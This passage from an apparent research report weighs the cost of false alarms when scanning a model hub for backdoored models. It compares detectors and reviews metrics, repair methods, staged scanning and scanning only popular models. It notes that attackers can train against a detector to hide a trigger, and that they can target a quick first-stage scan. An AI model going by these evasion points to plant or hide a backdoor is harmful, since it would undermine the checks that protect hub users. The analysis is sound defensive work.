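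For half of all flags on the hypothetical hub to be correct, the scanner could raise only about 18 false alarms, one for each backdoored model it correctly flags. That requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 114,000. To establish a rate that low, researchers would need to test the scanner on some 340,000 clean models without a single false alarm. That is many times the number of models in all of TrojAI's official datasets.

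If backdoors are rare, nearly all the models on a hub are clean, so the share of a random sample that the scanner flags is a good estimate of its false positive rate. A hub could run this test without knowing which models are backdoored, and researchers would not have to train 340,000 clean models themselves. The estimate is less useful when the false positive rate is very low, because a random sample of 340,000 models from the hypothetical hub would contain three or four backdoored ones. Somebody would have to investigate the few flags to find out which were false.

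### Two scanners with the same AUROC

AUROC ignores the base rate because it compares one backdoored model with one clean model at a time. Mazeika and colleagues mention scanning model-sharing libraries as a practical use of the detectors in their contest. A detector with the winner's AUROC of 99.98% would wrongly rank the clean model as more suspicious in about 8,000 of the hypothetical hub's 40 million pairs.

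Two scanners with the same AUROC of 99.98% could distribute those 8,000 errors very differently. One might rank 400 clean models above all 20 backdoored ones, so an analyst working down the list would investigate 400 clean models before reaching the first backdoor. The other might rank 19 backdoored models at the top and the last one below 8,000 clean models, so the analyst would find 19 backdoors in the first 19 investigations.

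A contest with 500 clean test models is too small to distinguish these two scanners reliably. One false alarm among 500 is a false positive rate of 0.2%, which would mean 4,000 false alarms on the hub. The 400 clean models that the first scanner wrongly flags are 0.02% of all clean models there, so a sample of 500 would probably include none of them.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists both problems among the common pitfalls of security research. It warns that a detector's ROC curve can look excellent while its precision is too low for practical use. Its example is a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate. On the hypothetical hub, such a detector would find all or nearly all of the 20 backdoored models but also flag 20,000 clean ones.

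A better measure for hub scanners would be the detection rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) reports that developers tune antivirus engines this way, and that experts consider a rate of about 1 in 10,000 or lower tolerable. At 1 in 10,000, the hub would have 200 false alarms. With each scanner's threshold set to allow that many, the first scanner would detect none of the backdoored models and the second would detect 95%.

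The same paper describes precision@k, the share of the k most suspicious cases that are real. It suits a team that can investigate only k cases a day. With k = 100, the first scanner would score 0% and the second 19%. Precision@k depends on the base rate, so researchers would have to calculate it for a realistic mixture of models rather than a contest's even split.

### Clean models trained in other ways

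All these bounds apply only if the clean models in the test resemble those scanned later. Three detectors from 2026 show how false alarms can arise on unfamiliar clean models, or on clean models of any kind.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a detector that compares a fine-tuned language model with the public model it came from. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the weight changes act on that token, then scores how unusual this is compared with a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same public model. Tokens from the trigger should score high. The detector flags a model if its highest token score exceeds the highest score in a separate group of clean models.

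Khilar first measured the false positive rate on models trained with a single recipe. In a later test, the detector flagged two of six clean models. Both had been fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and their scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold. Khilar then rescaled every model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. The corrected detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run of 50 suspect models.

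The correction deals with one known difference between training recipes. Six clean models produced no false alarms, which leaves an upper bound of 39% on the false alarm rate. The detector's method of setting its threshold also limits how low that rate can be. If the threshold is the highest score among n clean models, another clean model from the same source has about a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it. For the Qwen models, the threshold depended on a single clean model, so a second would have had an even chance of exceeding it. Reaching the rate that the hypothetical hub requires would take about 114,000 clean models with this method.

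Making the detector harder to evade could also raise its false positive rate. Khilar found that an attacker who trains against the detector can push the trigger out of first place in the overall ranking. In every case tested, though, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the ten parts of the model that the detector examines, so reporting the top token from each part would recover it. Khilar has not measured how this change would affect false alarms on clean models.

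*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or target. It labels each model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". In a first trial, it labelled three backdoored models correctly but called all five clean models suspicious, mostly because rare or special tokens produced unusual results. In a later trial with 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored models correctly but called the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, suspicious.

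If a hub investigated every suspicious model, this scanner would not narrow the search. The hub could instead act only on the "backdoored" label, which the scanner gave to none of the clean models. However, Tanveer refined the labelling rule on some of the same models, so the results are not an independent test of the false positive rate. Tanveer also tried a rule based on weight changes, which flagged a harmless fine-tuned model. That model's largest outlier score was 14.1, compared with 14.6 for a backdoored model trained with the same type of adapter.

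In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) look for backdoors in image classifiers by training a small adapter towards each possible label. If a backdoor already leads to a label, the model should need only a small adjustment, in a direction already prominent in its weights. The method measures this once with real pictures and once with pictures generated from the model. If both measurements point to the same label, it treats that label as the backdoor's target.

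The two measurements agreed on about 70% of the backdoored classifiers, and the label they agreed on was almost always right. But they also agreed on 12 of 48 clean classifiers. Ten of these false alarms were among the 24 models with ten labels, and two were among the 24 with many more. This is expected, because two measurements are more likely to match by chance when there are fewer labels. On the hypothetical hub, a false positive rate of 25% would mean half a million false alarms.

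Erbacher argues that researchers should analyse false positives as thoroughly as true positives. Khilar's correction supports this, since it came from finding out what was different about the wrongly flagged models. A hub could investigate its own false alarms in the same way if there were few enough of them.

### What false alarms cost

If an analyst needs two hours to dismiss each false alarm, the 12,000 false alarms on the hypothetical hub would take 24,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person. That is more than 1,300 hours for each backdoor found. Two hours is probably optimistic, because the analyst has to decide whether someone trained a suspicious behaviour into the model on purpose.

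A hub also has to weigh false alarms against missed backdoors. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) proposes judging security classifiers by the cost of their mistakes, with separate costs for a false positive (C_FP) and a false negative (C_FN). For N_FP false positives and N_FN false negatives, the total is

cost = C_FP·N_FP + C_FN·N_FN.

The scan catches about 18 of the 20 backdoors that the hub would otherwise miss, but it also adds 12,000 false alarms. It therefore reduces the total harm only if a missed backdoor does at least 683 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could easily be true of a model that thousands of companies use to write software, but it is less likely for an experimental upload that hardly anyone has downloaded.

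False alarms also harm the people who uploaded the models. If the hub removed or publicly labelled every flagged model, it would wrongly accuse the uploaders of about 12,000 models. This has already happened on a small scale with malware scans, when Hugging Face labelled 21 harmless pickle files "unsafe". Someone accused of hiding a backdoor in the weights would find it harder to clear their name, because no available test can prove that a large model has none. Users may also learn to ignore warnings that are nearly always wrong. A hub could limit the harm by keeping flags private until an analyst has checked them, but any model with a real backdoor would stay online until then.

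Automatic repair would avoid the queue, but it can damage clean models. Arazzi and Nocera ran their repair method on the 12 clean classifiers that their detector had wrongly flagged. The classifiers lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on average and 4.7 at most. Two older repair methods that removed backdoors at least as thoroughly lowered the accuracy of clean models by an average of 20 to 31 points.

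Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Tanveer's scans took between 6.6 and 145.6 seconds per model, so scanning 2 million models would take one machine between five months and nine years. At BAIT's five minutes per model, the same job would take one machine 19 years, or 100 machines about ten weeks. Arazzi and Nocera's method trains an adapter for each label, so a classifier with 1,000 labels needs 1,000 short training runs. They suggest ranking the labels with a quick test and training adapters only for the most suspicious, but did not evaluate this version.

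### Scanning in stages

Defenders of scanning can reply that a hub could scan every model quickly, then run a slower scan on those flagged. Suppose the first scan takes ten seconds and has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the second takes five minutes and has the 87.8% and 0.6% used above. The two detection rates multiply, as do the two false positive rates, if the scans' mistakes are independent, meaning that a clean model flagged by the first scan is no more likely than other clean models to be flagged by the second, and a backdoored model missed by one scan is no more likely than other backdoored models to be missed by the other.

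| Stage | Backdoored models remaining | Clean models remaining | Share backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uploads | 20 | 1,999,980 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first scan | 18 | 20,000 | 0.09% |
| Flagged by both scans | 16 | 120 | 12% |

The analysts now have about 136 models to investigate instead of 12,000, and roughly one in nine of them is backdoored. But the hub finds 16 backdoors instead of 18, and running both stages takes about ten months on one machine.

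In the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues call the importance of redundant defences a critical insight of the programme. Redundancy can mean flagging a model when any one of several detectors flags it, which catches more backdoors but produces more false alarms. Staged scanning flags a model only when every detector does, so it produces fewer false alarms but catches fewer backdoors.

The independence assumption is probably too favourable. A clean model may have a natural trojan, a trigger-like weakness acquired in ordinary training, which could set off both scans. An unusual learning rate or extensive fine-tuning could do the same. Arazzi and Nocera's two measurements agreed on 10 of 24 clean models with ten labels, whereas two random choices of label would agree on only two or three. When their method also examined the classifier's last layer, the share of held-out clean models with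 a false agreement rose from zero to about two-thirds. They attribute this to a bias in that layer that affected both measurements.

Such overlap would quickly cancel the benefit. If the second scan flagged 20% of the clean models that the first had wrongly flagged, instead of 0.6%, the analysts would face 4,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 250 would be correct. An attacker could also concentrate on evading the quick scan.

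Researchers could test the whole sequence on clean models, but they would need many. About 300 clean models without a false alarm are enough to show that the first scan's false-alarm rate is below 1%, and 500 are enough to show that the second scan's is no higher than 0.6%. Unless the scans' mistakes are known to be independent, researchers have to test both scans together. To show that the combined rate is no higher than the 1 in 17,000 in the example, they would need about 50,000 clean models, none of which set off both scans.

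### Scanning only widely used models

A hub could also scan only its most popular models. Scanning the top 10,000 with the original single scanner would produce about 60 false alarms, which a small team could investigate. But scanning fewer models does not raise precision unless backdoors are more common among them. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the top 10,000 would most likely contain no backdoored models, in which case every flag would be false.

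Attackers who want many victims have a reason to make their uploads popular, so the base rate may be higher among popular models. If two of the top 10,000 were backdoored, the scanner would probably find both, and about one flag in 35 would be correct. Each find would also protect more people than one in an obscure model. An upload can become popular within hours, as the fake Privacy Filter seemed to, so the hub would have to scan models as they became popular, not just occasionally. Scanning only popular models would still miss a backdoor in a little-used model aimed at one organisation.
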